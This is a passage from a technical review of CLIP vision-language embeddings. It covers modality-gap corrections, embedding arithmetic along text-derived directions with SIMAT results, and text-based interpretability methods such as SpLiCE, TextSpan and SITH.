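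The same distortion affects retrieval. Sharma and Saxena countered it by multiplying each candidate's score by its remaining length raised to a power they predicted from the geometry. This raised mean recall from 0.707 to 0.844, close to the 0.851 of the original embeddings. The predicted power was always greater than 1, so the correction both undid the division and penalised candidates far along the axis, as the deleted term had done.

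The signs in the table are more reliable than the sizes. Sharma and Saxena predicted 10 of 12 signs correctly for a model left out of the analysis, but only one of seven measured effects fell within its predicted range. The gain from mean-centring also depends on the dataset. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) found that the change in CLIP's accuracy from mean-centring ranged from −4.2 points on a set of flower photographs to +4.1 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. EuroSAT was one of the five datasets behind Sharma and Saxena's average.

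### Predictions that concentrate on a few classes

Sato's team studied the shift that Liang's team had applied to CLIP, followed by the same rescaling:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha g,\qquad t_c\leftarrow t_c+\alpha g,\qquad g=\mu_I-\mu_T .$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, the two means are equal before rescaling. Across ten datasets, small shifts often improved accuracy, but $\alpha=0.5$ lowered it by an average of 15.1 points. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) also found that a shift to close the gap greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100.

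The errors were concentrated in a few classes. At the settings with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 predictions went from right to wrong, and the five most common wrong classes in each dataset received on average 67% of them. Sato's team call this prediction-level hubness, after hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional spaces to be the nearest neighbours of many others.

Before rescaling, the correction adds $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$ to the score of class $c$, whatever the image shows. Substituting the definition of $g$ gives

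$$-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c=-\alpha\,\mu_I\cdot t_c+\alpha\,\mu_T\cdot t_c .$$

The first part reduces the advantage of classes that score highly on every image, as mean-centring does. The second part favours prompts that resemble the average prompt, and mean-centring has no such term.

The class bias $-g\cdot t_c$ predicted which classes would attract too many images. Within each dataset, its rank correlation with the number of predictions per class averaged 0.74. Subtracting the bias from the scores reduced the concentration of predictions on all ten datasets and in most cases recovered part of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence that the bias is a cause of both problems, although the partial recovery suggests that rescaling also lowers accuracy. Mean-centring after the shift reduced the average difference in accuracy between the best and worst shift strengths from 18.5 points to 0.2.

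The problem persisted with a larger model and with better prompts. CLIP ViT-L/14 still lost 10.5 points on average at $\alpha=0.5$, and 22 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with detailed class descriptions written by a language model fell from 63.5% to 46.3%.

A smaller gap does not have to reduce accuracy, however. CLIPRefine, which narrows the gap through extra training, kept or improved accuracy without concentrating the predictions. Chowers and colleagues moved one modality towards the other's mean and report that many models became more robust without losing accuracy. If a change of wording moves a caption embedding $y$ by $n$, its squared distance from an image $x$ changes by

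$$-2(x-y)\cdot n+\lVert n\rVert^2 .$$

The first term tends to be larger when the image and caption are far apart, so a smaller gap makes predictions less sensitive to wording. Changing the caption template alone can lower a CLIP-style model's accuracy by more than 6%.

### Choosing a correction for the task

Ranking images by a prompt difference needs no correction, because the gap shifts every image's score by the same amount. Mean-centring the image embeddings without rescaling them leaves the order unchanged. Rescaling them afterwards can change the order, because it divides each score by the image's distance from the average image embedding.

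A single prompt contains the text constant $c_T$. Because $x\cdot c_T$ varies between images, subtracting the average text embedding from the prompt can change how the images rank. Tokas and colleagues tested this subtraction in their patch-hiding method. On celebrity faces, without orthogonalisation, it raised the correlation with their reference values from 0.186 to 0.349 for OpenCLIP-H, made almost no difference for SigLIP, and lowered the correlation from 0.409 to 0.371 for CLIP. On everyday scenes, it helped all four encoders they tried.

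**Thresholding images.** To decide which portraits show a smile, a user should subtract the average image embedding from each portrait's embedding or, equivalently, the average score from each score. The average should come from similar images with a reasonable balance of smiling and unsmiling faces. If only 5% of the portraits show a smile, their average is close to that of the unsmiling portraits, so nearly half of those could score above zero. A few labelled images would then give a better threshold.

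**Comparing images with words.** Full mean-centring of both modalities is the safest of the four operations for choosing among words for a picture, but results vary across datasets, so it is worth testing first. The case for it is much stronger when images and text are ranked in the same list. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a growing share of a collection of text documents with screenshots of the same text. CLIP's NDCG@10 was 0.22 with text alone and 0.36 with screenshots alone, but it fell to 0.02 with 99% screenshots because the few remaining text documents outranked relevant screenshots for almost any text query. Mean-centring largely removed this drop, and it raised NDCG@10 by up to 26 points on the researchers' own benchmark of mixed documents.

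Mean-centring does not make image and text embeddings interchangeable. The two distributions remained distinguishable afterwards in 21 of the 23 combinations that Sharma and Saxena tested. However, matching the distributions more closely does not always help. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that matching the means gave better retrieval than a method that made the two distributions nearly identical.

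## Moving image embeddings along text-derived directions

Suppose a user has a photo of a cat on grass and wants a similar photo of a dog. They can add a multiple of a text-derived direction to the photo's embedding $x$ and search for the image nearest to the result:

$$x'=x+\lambda d,\qquad d=t^+-t^- .$$

Here $t^+$ is the embedding of "dog", $t^-$ is the embedding of "cat", and the strength $\lambda$ sets how far the embedding moves. Each candidate image has an embedding $z$ of length 1, so the search ranks candidates by

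$$x'\cdot z=x\cdot z+\lambda\,d\cdot z .$$

The first term measures similarity to the original photo. The second is the score that sorts images from cat-like to dog-like, multiplied by the strength. Take three candidates:

| Candidate | Similarity to the photo | Score on the direction | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 | Total at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cat on grass | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
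| Dog on grass | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.65 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

At a strength of 1, the search returns another cat. At 3 it returns the right picture, and at 6 it returns a dog in the wrong place. A strength of 1 can be too weak because scores on a prompt difference often vary by only a few hundredths, while similarities between photos can vary by much more.

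### Strength and spherical interpolation

Adding $\lambda d$ changes the length of the embedding to

$$\lVert x+\lambda d\rVert=\sqrt{1+2\lambda\,x\cdot d+\lambda^2\lVert d\rVert^2}.$$

Rescaling the result to length 1 divides everything in it by its length. If $d$ contains none of the grass, the lighting or the camera angle, they keep their proportions to one another, but together they make up a smaller share of the embedding. Anything unwanted in $d$ grows with the strength. If "grey hair" minus "hair" also contains some age, tripling the strength triples the added age.

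Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper behind the image generator DALL-E 2, used a different formula. They scaled the prompt difference to length 1, called the result a text diff, and rotated the image embedding towards it. If $u=d/\lVert d\rVert$ is the text diff and $\Omega$ is its angle with $x$, this spherical interpolation gives

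$$x_\theta=\frac{\sin((1-\theta)\Omega)\,x+\sin(\theta\Omega)\,u}{\sin\Omega}.$$

At $\theta=0$ the image embedding is unchanged, and at $\theta=1$ nothing of it remains. The researchers usually stopped between 0.25 and 0.50.

Both formulas combine $x$ with a positive multiple of $d$, so after rescaling to unit length they follow the same arc on the sphere. They differ only in how the user sets the distance moved along that arc. The table assumes that the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so their difference has length 0.45, and that the image embedding is perpendicular to this difference.

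| Strength λ | Length before rescaling | Cosine with the original | Equivalent θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The difference between two unit-length prompt embeddings is 41% longer when their cosine is 0.8 than when it is 0.9, so the same $\lambda$ moves the image embedding further. The text diff always has length 1, which makes $\theta$ easier to reuse across prompts but discards any information the length carries about the size of the change.

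In the examples from Ramesh's team, a winter landscape turns into an autumn one and a Victorian house into a modern one. These pictures are weak evidence that the arithmetic preserves the rest of the scene, because the generator also received a second code containing the details of the original picture that the CLIP embedding lacks. The team also report that edits worked well when they subtracted only "a photo" or nothing, so attractive edits don't require a direction that isolates the concept.

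### The SIMAT test

*Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval* (Couairon, Douze and colleagues, 2021) introduced SIMAT, a test of how often this arithmetic finds the right image. It contains 5,989 images, each labelled with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "man, sitting on, chair". Each of about 18,000 queries changes one of the three. The search has to return an image other than the original.

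The researchers check each search result with OSCAR, a separate image-text matching model. A search succeeds if OSCAR gives the caption of the changed scene a probability above 0.5 for the retrieved image. The researchers kept only queries for which OSCAR did not match that caption to the original photo, so retrieving an image of the unchanged scene should fail. Each query of a common type counts less toward the final score.

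The arithmetic on plain CLIP was compared with two other searches. One replaced the photo with the closest caption in the dataset and added the direction to that caption's embedding. The other searched with the caption of the changed scene and ignored the photo.

| Query | Top result succeeds | One of the top five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Photo plus direction, λ = 1 | 15.9% | 39.2% |
| Photo plus direction, λ = 3 | 35.4% | 67.6% |
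| Closest caption plus direction | 39.7% | 71.0% |
| Caption of the changed scene | 65.9% | 95.6% |

Tripling the strength more than doubled the success rate, as in the cat example. Replacing the photo with a caption worked slightly better still, even though a short caption leaves out most of the picture. *Let's Transfer Transformations of Shared Semantic Representations* (2019), which used an earlier image-text model, had found that a method that transformed the image embedding directly worked better than going through text.

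In the last row, a search that ignores the photo scores highest because OSCAR checks only the subject, the relation and the object. SIMAT doesn't measure whether other details, such as the lawn or the light, stay the same. The strength that scores best may therefore be too high for a user who wants to change nothing else in the photo.

A successful search doesn't show that the moved embedding lands where the edited photo would be, either. Let $v$ be the change in the image embedding when the cat becomes a dog, and $c$ the cosine between $v$ and $d$. The strength that brings $x+\lambda d$ closest to $x+v$ is

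$$\lambda^*=c\,\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert},$$

and a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the original distance remains. For this to equal 3, the image change would have to be at least three times as long as the text change. If it is shorter, a strength of 3 overshoots the closest point and still gives a better ranking.

### Fine-tuning and the modality gap

Fine-tuning CLIP on captioned photographs raises SIMAT scores considerably. *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Oh, So et al., 2022) compares several ways of fine-tuning on COCO. Its own method mixes image and caption embeddings and uses the mixtures as additional negative examples, which fills the space between the two groups of embeddings.

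| Model | SIMAT score |
|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 34.5 |
| Plain CLIP with a shift to reduce the gap | 34.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the usual loss | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuned with mixed embeddings | 44.4 |

For comparison, an image network and a text network never trained together scored 6.1. Text differences in plain CLIP therefore carry a good deal of information about images, although most searches still fail.

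A smaller gap between image and text embeddings doesn't explain the rise from 34.5 to 42.3. Oh's team found that the usual fine-tuning left images and text in separate clusters, and that shifting plain CLIP's embeddings to reduce the gap changed the score by only 0.1. This is because the shift in the text embeddings cancels in $d$, and the shift in the image embeddings adds nearly the same amount to every candidate's score.

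Fahim and colleagues reported results that seem to favour the gap as an explanation. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with the usual loss and with two losses that narrow the gap. The two gap-narrowing losses both pull matched pairs together and spread each modality's embeddings over the sphere, and one also pushes mismatched images and captions apart. The gap sizes below are for their 128-dimensional models.

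| Loss | Distance between means | SIMAT score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.66 | 36.02 |
| With matched-pair and spreading terms | 0.08 | 42.18 |
| Also spreading mismatched pairs | 0.14 | 42.47 |

The model with the smallest gap did not score highest, though the difference of 0.29 is too small to mean much. More seriously, the new losses changed several things at once, including how far apart the image embeddings are. Fahim's team also replaced CLIP's final projection with a smaller, randomly initialised one before fine-tuning, so their scores are not directly comparable with plain CLIP's.

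The fixed strength is another possible explanation. Increasing the strength from 1 to 3 raises plain CLIP's score by almost 20 points. If the new losses increased $d\cdot z$ relative to the similarities between photos, a strength of 1 would be closer to the best value for those models, and their scores would rise even if their directions were no more accurate. Comparing each model at its own best strength would separate the effect of strength from that of more accurate directions.

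Couairon's team kept CLIP frozen and trained one linear layer on top of each encoder with COCO captions, varying the training temperature. The best strength fell as the temperature rose. The highest score on the half of SIMAT they used for tuning was 48.2, at a temperature of 0.1 and a strength of 1. They report a gain of about 33 points over plain CLIP at a strength of 1, but the gain over plain CLIP at a strength of 3 is about 13 points.

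The strength probably falls because, at a high temperature, the model needs larger differences between cosines to identify the right caption with confidence. Training then enlarges the scores on text directions, so a smaller multiplier is enough. Part of the remaining gain probably comes from training on suitable pictures. COCO, like SIMAT, consists largely of everyday scenes with people, animals and common objects, and its captions describe how they interact.

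Methods that narrow the gap between image and text embeddings don't always help. When Oh's team fine-tuned on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, their mixing method scored 38.9, compared with 40.8 for the usual loss.

### Training on differences between pairs

The arithmetic works perfectly when the caption difference between any two photos takes one photo's embedding exactly to the other's. For photos $i$ and $j$ with captions $y_i$ and $y_j$, this means

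$$x_i+(y_j-y_i)=x_j,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad x_i-y_i=x_j-y_j .$$

Every image must therefore differ from its caption by the same vector, whose length doesn't matter. An average difference of zero doesn't guarantee this, because the differences can still vary widely from pair to pair.

Magnanini's master's thesis, *Multimodal Arithmetic for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval* (2025), found this pattern in trained models. SIMAT scores had almost no relationship with the size of the gap or the closeness of matched pairs. They had a mild but significant positive relationship with a measure of how consistently the differences agree across modalities.

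The thesis also turns the condition into a training objective. The loss uses $x_i+y_j-y_i$ as a query and rewards the model for ranking image $j$ above the other images in the batch. A batch of $N$ captioned images provides $N^2$ such queries, so training doesn't require examples of edited photos. Many of these queries make little sense because they link unrelated images, such as a dog and a serving of mashed potatoes, that no reasonable editing instruction would connect. Magnanini therefore tested ways of weighting pairs by their similarity.

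Fine-tuning on COCO with this loss gave a SIMAT score of 48%, and the thesis reports a previous best of 42%. But Couairon's linear layers had already reached 48.2% on the tuning half with an ordinary contrastive loss. The two scores are not strictly comparable because they come from different halves, which contain different queries. Still, it is unclear how much the special objective adds to a well-chosen temperature and strength.

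### Do image and text differences point the same way?

In *DeltaEdit*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued that differences between CLIP embeddings match across images and text much better than the embeddings themselves do. They took pairs of captioned face photographs, subtracted one image embedding from the other, and did the same with the caption embeddings. They plotted the embeddings and the differences with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. The image and text embeddings formed separate clouds, while the two sets of differences lay very close together. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaSpace*, repeated the plot with COCO and described the cosine between matching differences as high.

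These plots do not establish that the image differences are parallel to the corresponding caption differences. Subtraction cancels the constant offset between the modalities, so both sets of differences centre on zero if the order within each pair is random. The two clouds could then overlap even if each image difference were far from its own caption difference. A stronger test would compare the cosine similarities of matching image and caption differences with those of mismatched ones.

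Liu and colleagues reported an average cosine of 0.315 between the mean-centred embeddings of images and their captions. For two random photos, the cosine between the difference in their image embeddings and the difference in their caption embeddings should be roughly the same, because the expected dot product and squared lengths are all twice as large as for single centred embeddings. Moving one photo's embedding along the caption difference by the best step length would therefore leave about 95% of the distance to the other photo.

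To support their claim, Lyu's teams also trained a network to predict edits from differences between image embeddings, then gave it differences between prompt embeddings instead. It still produced the requested edits. A network trained on whole image embeddings failed the same test, turning every portrait into an average face with the requested attribute. Differences therefore transfer better from images to text than whole embeddings do, although a network can learn to use a direction that is only partly right.

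The agreement may be better for a single attribute. Koishigarina and colleagues found low cosine similarities between image and text probes, but this doesn't settle the question, because probes give directions for detecting an attribute, not for changing it.

A better measurement would use pairs of images that differ in only one attribute. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) uses such pairs to check whether the same edit moves embeddings in a consistent direction. It adds a red patch to the top right of chest X-rays and subtracts each original's embedding from that of its altered copy. Averaging these differences would give an image-derived direction to compare with a text-derived one, such as the embedding of "an X-ray with a red patch" minus that of "an X-ray".

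### Shifts towards a described domain

A direction can also represent the difference between two kinds of image. An engineer who has labelled photos but wants a classifier that works on paintings could create training examples by adding the text embedding of "a painting" minus that of "a photo" to each photo's embedding. This assumes that every photo's embedding should change in the same way.

LADS (2023) instead trains a small network to shift each embedding in the direction of the text difference while keeping the class recognisable to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The shift can therefore differ between a bird and a car. LADS then trains the final classifier on both the original and shifted embeddings. It can correct for side effects on the class, but it still depends on the prompts to describe the domain well because the text direction guides the training.

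Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TMT*, used a text direction to adapt CLIP to infrared images and compared it with several controls. They wrote one description of ordinary photographs and one of infrared images, covering properties such as colour, texture and heat contrast. The difference between the two embeddings, scaled to length 1, gave the direction $u$. They had about 70,000 pairs of infrared and ordinary images of the same scenes, and trained the image encoder so that

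$$x_{\text{infrared}}+\alpha u\approx x_{\text{ordinary}},$$

with $\alpha=0.3$. Feedback from an image generator provided a second training signal. For the controls, they repeated the training with other directions. The image-mean direction is the average embedding of the ordinary images minus that of the infrared images. Classification accuracy is an average over four datasets whose sources did not contribute to the training images. Retrieval is the share of searches between infrared images and captions that found the right match in the top 20.

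| Direction used in training | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Text, full descriptions | 48.92% | 38.28% |
| Text, names of the two image types only | 46.57% | 37.26% |
| Image-mean | 46.40% | 35.31% |
| No shift | 46.18% | 34.14% |
| Random, average of three | 46.06% | 36.85% |
| Reversed text direction | 40.22% | 33.13% |

In classification, the text direction scored 2.52 points higher than the image-mean direction, and reversing it lowered the score by 8.70 points. Random directions did no better than no shift, so the content of the direction clearly matters for classification. The retrieval results are less clear, because random directions scored 2.71 points higher than no shift, and both random and image-mean directions slightly outscored the text direction when only the top match counted.

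Every control required a new training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. But the text direction's lead over the image-mean direction does not depend on a precise shift strength $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4, the text direction scored at least 47.61% in classification. At 0.5 it fell to 45.41%, below the result with no shift.

These results do not show that the text direction is closer to the real change between infrared and ordinary images than the image-mean direction is. Because the team adds the shift only during training, the encoder's output at test time should lie near $x_{\text{ordinary}}-\alpha u$, ignoring length. This point is shifted slightly towards the infrared description, which may help images match the class prompts, since those also mention infrared features such as heat contrast.

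The image-mean direction could even perform worse because it is accurate. If adding it already corrects the average difference between infrared and ordinary images, the encoder has less to learn, and the correction is lost when the team removes the shift. A direct test would leave CLIP unchanged, add each direction to the infrared embeddings, and measure how close they come to the embeddings of ordinary images.

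### Fine-grained changes

A single direction works less well when the required change depends on the image or on small distinctions. On FLIRv2, an infrared dataset with detailed categories of vehicles and roadside objects, the adapted encoder scored 42.57%, compared with 45.20% for a model trained on infrared images with text. Wang and colleagues suggest that one global shift may not be enough to distinguish these categories. The captions used to train the other model may also have improved its score.

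Image editing has similar problems. When Lyu and colleagues tested StyleCLIP, asking for a "blue suit" also tended to turn the eyes blue, open the mouth slightly and add earrings. The best edit strength also differed between requests. It was 1 for "big eyes" and 4 for "black clothes". These strengths apply to the generator's controls, so they aren't values of $\lambda$, but they show that a setting tuned on one attribute may fail on another.

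Choosing the source prompt carefully can reduce some side effects. Subtracting "face with black hair" from "face with a smile" moves the result towards a smile but also away from black hair. Lyu's team therefore uses only "face" as the source and puts every requested attribute in the target prompt. They also argue that the subtraction gives more weight to the words that describe the edit, which helps because CLIP responds weakly to fine details in a prompt.

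Even a well-chosen pair of prompts gives the same direction for every image. *Preserve or Modify* (2025) proposes a measure of editing quality that estimates the required change for each source image and target text. In some of its examples, this change is close to the fixed prompt difference, but in others it has a different direction because the edit must preserve more of the source image.

*Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) replaces the added vector with a transformation that depends on a named attribute, in order to find images that share that attribute. Given a picture of a fruit and the word "style", the transformed embedding first retrieves different fruits drawn in the same style, whereas plain CLIP favours images of the same fruit.

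## Describing an image embedding as a sum of parts named in words

A concept direction scores each image for one concept, which the user has to choose in advance. To find out what an embedding contains without guessing, researchers split the vector into parts and look for words that fit each part. SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings) writes the finished embedding as a weighted sum of word embeddings. Other methods separate what each component of the image encoder adds to the embedding, then name those contributions.

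### SpLiCE's weighted list of words

Bhalla and colleagues took their vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. They kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They left out captions marked as unsafe, near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and phrases whose embedding is close to the average of the two words' embeddings.

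SpLiCE starts with mean-centring to reduce the modality gap. It subtracts the average COCO image from the image embedding and the average vocabulary entry from each word embedding, then rescales everything to length 1. Let $z$ be the centred image embedding, and let the columns of $C$ be the centred word embeddings. The aim is to get close to $z$ with as few words as possible. Trying every subset of 15,000 words would take far too long, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem, known as the lasso:

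$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j .$$

The first term measures how far the weighted sum of word embeddings is from the image embedding. The second grows with the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list of words. To turn the list back into an ordinary embedding, the user adds the average image embedding to $Cw$ and rescales the result.

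Suppose the vocabulary has three entries, "yellow" at $(1,0)$, "fruit" at $(0,1)$ and "lemon" at $(0.6,0.8)$, and a photo of a lemon has the centred embedding $(0.6,0.8)$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the best weights for two possible word lists are:

| Words used | Weights | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" and "fruit" | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| "lemon" | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

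SpLiCE returns "lemon" alone. If the vocabulary did not contain "lemon", it would return "yellow" and "fruit" for the same photo.

The weights cannot be negative because many concepts have no opposite, and even real antonyms do not point in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine after centring was 0.14, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. Allowing negative weights made the reconstruction slightly closer to the original but added more words for things not in the picture.

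The lists can reveal unexpected patterns in a dataset. "Lilac flowers" ranked high for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation photos contained purple flowers. For the "woman" class of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common words. At least 70 of the 600 images showed women who were partly undressed or wearing bikinis or underwear. But the list for ImageNet's kimono class included "doll", even though all the pictures showed real people.

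### How accuracy depends on the number of words

Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 words per image. To measure what a short list loses, they rebuilt each embedding from its words and used it for zero-shot classification. These are the results with 20 to 35 words:

| Dataset | Original embedding | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
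| VOC2007 | 92% | 83% |

With 512 words, as many as the embedding has dimensions, ImageNet accuracy matched the original embedding's 55.2%, but a list that long is no longer a summary. ImageNet is hard to classify with short lists partly because many of its classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that can't be named in one or two common words. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably.

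### Splitting the embedding by layer, head and patch

A word list describes the finished embedding but not how the encoder produced it. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the embedding into contributions from different parts of the encoder. The method relies on the structure of the vision transformer, the type of network that most CLIP image encoders now use.

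A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one by a vector. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the patches and becomes the image embedding at the end. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between these vectors, and an MLP, a small network that processes each vector separately. Both add their output to the class token instead of replacing it. If the class token starts as $z^0$, and layer $l$ adds $a^l$ from attention and $m^l$ from the MLP, the embedding before rescaling is

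$$x=Pz^0+\sum_l Pa^l+\sum_l Pm^l ,$$

where $P$ is the final projection into the joint space. (The encoder also normalises the class token just before the projection. For a given image this is only a fixed scaling and shift, which the sum can absorb.)

The attention term splits further. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Head $h$ multiplies each patch vector $z_i$ by a matrix $W^{l,h}$ and averages the results with attention weights $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, which add up to 1. So

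$$Pa^l=\sum_h\sum_i c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i .$$

Every $c_{i,l,h}$ is a vector in the joint space, so its dot product with a text embedding shows how much one patch contributes to that text's score through one head. Here is an invented example for a photo of a dog on grass and the prompt "a dog":

| | Dog patch | Grass patch | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal head | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
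| Location head | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Patch total | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The row totals show how much each head contributes to the score, and the column totals show how much each image position contributes. Deleting the location head would lower the score from 0.21 to 0.13, mostly by removing the contribution from the grass.

The split is exact, but it covers only direct contributions. If an early layer detects fur and a later head uses that information, the split attributes the result entirely to the later head. To see which direct contributions matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. Doing this for all the MLPs in a ViT-L/14 model lowered zero-shot accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing it for every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, so they studied the 64 heads in those four layers.

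Summing over heads gives a map of which patches support a given class. When these maps were used to separate objects from their backgrounds, they labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method tested. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the patch contributions to build separate embeddings for the object and the background. It counts a patch as background to the extent that the patch fails to match any class, then subtracts the background's class scores from the image's. This could fail where the background bias is strongest, because if a patch of water matches "waterbird" after the two often appeared together in training, the method treats the water as part of the bird.

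### TextSpan and the roles of attention heads

To name what a head contributes, Gandelsman and colleagues record its output for many images and run an algorithm called TextSpan. It resembles principal component analysis, except that every component has to come from a list of candidate sentences:

1. Restrict each candidate's text embedding to the space that the head's outputs span.
2. Compute the dot product of each candidate with every output, and choose the candidate whose dot products vary most across images.
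3. Remove the chosen direction from all the outputs and from all the remaining candidates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there are enough sentences.

Suppose a head's outputs for four photos are $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the candidates are "red" at $(1,0)$ and "sunset" at $(0.8,0.6)$. The dot products with "red" have a variance of 4.5 and those with "sunset" 3.06, so "red" is chosen first. Removing the "red" direction leaves "sunset" at $(0,0.6)$, which then accounts for the rest of the variation. But this second direction no longer includes the redness of a sunset, so the label "sunset" is misleading. Any candidate chosen after the first can be misleading in the same way.

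The candidates were 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For some heads, the top sentences had an obvious theme:

| Theme | Some of the top descriptions |
|---|---|
| Places | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

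Other heads responded to colours, animals or textures, but many had no clear theme. For example, the list for one head in layer 20 starts with a police car, Laos, an alpine chalet, a small object and a desert sandstorm. The themes may look neater than they are, because after seeing the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more sentences about the patterns they had found, such as colours. The list for a head that responds partly to colour could then draw on more colour sentences.

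### Removing location heads on Waterbirds

Gandelsman and colleagues used the themes to try to correct CLIP's reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds, where the model tends to mistake landbirds on water for waterbirds and waterbirds on land for landbirds. They read the descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to encode places or settings, and replaced those heads' outputs with averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst.

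| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five tries | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L/14, removing random heads could raise worst-group accuracy by 10 points, so the fairest estimate of the labels' contribution is the remaining 15 points. This is still good evidence that the labels identified heads that respond to the background. Removing the labelled heads lowered accuracy on waterbirds on water only from 93.1% to 92.1%. In the larger ViT-H/14, that accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, and the worst group improved much less.

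### Naming the weights without images

TextSpan's labels depend on the images used to collect the outputs. If those images include no snow, the algorithm can't discover a head's response to winter. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this by analysing each head's matrix $W$ directly. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the effect of $W$ on an input $z$ as

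$$zW=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(z\cdot u_i)\,v_i .$$

The head measures how far its input extends along $u_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $v_i$ to its output. A head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs, so the last four layers contain 4,096.

SITH projects each $v_i$ into the joint space and describes it as a non-negative sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a database of more than a million concepts. It picks the phrases one at a time. If $r$ is the part of the vector not yet explained and $S$ is the set of phrases chosen so far, the next phrase $\gamma$ is the one with the highest value of

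$$r\cdot\gamma+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{\gamma'\in S}\gamma\cdot\gamma' .$$

The second term favours phrases that resemble the ones already on the list. One vector got "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Another got "two girls", "doublepack", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that it stands for the number two. The method still needs some data, because it corrects for the modality gap with the average embedding of a large image collection. That correction is questionable here because it subtracts the whole average from every vector, although all the contributions together contain it only once.

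To edit the model on Waterbirds, the team had a language model rate how strongly each vector's list related to backgrounds, then set the strengths of the related vectors to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random vectors lowered it to 45.1%, so the labels did select relevant vectors. Setting TextSpan's location heads to zero gave 68.0%, so single vectors seem slightly better targets than whole heads. However, the original TextSpan experiment reached 72.9% by replacing heads with their average output.

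Gentile and colleagues also used the method to examine fine-tuning. Training the model on a flower dataset hardly changed its singular vectors. But when they decomposed the difference between the old and new weights, the method gave the leading vectors names such as "alpine flowers".

### Concept maps that keep zero-shot predictions

A list of words explains a classification best if the words' contributions add up to the class score. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, get this property from a learned matrix $A$ with one column per concept. Their method, EZPC, multiplies both the image embedding $x$ and the class embedding $t_k$ by $A$ and uses the dot product of the results as the score:

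$$s_k=(xA)\cdot(t_kA)=\sum_j (x\cdot A_j)(t_k\cdot A_j).$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept, and it is large only if the concept fits both the image and the class name.

The columns start as the text embeddings of several thousand phrases that GPT-3 wrote, such as "a red head" or "large wings". Training then balances a matching loss, which keeps each column near its phrase's embedding, with a reconstruction loss, which keeps the predicted probabilities near CLIP's. The encoders do not change.

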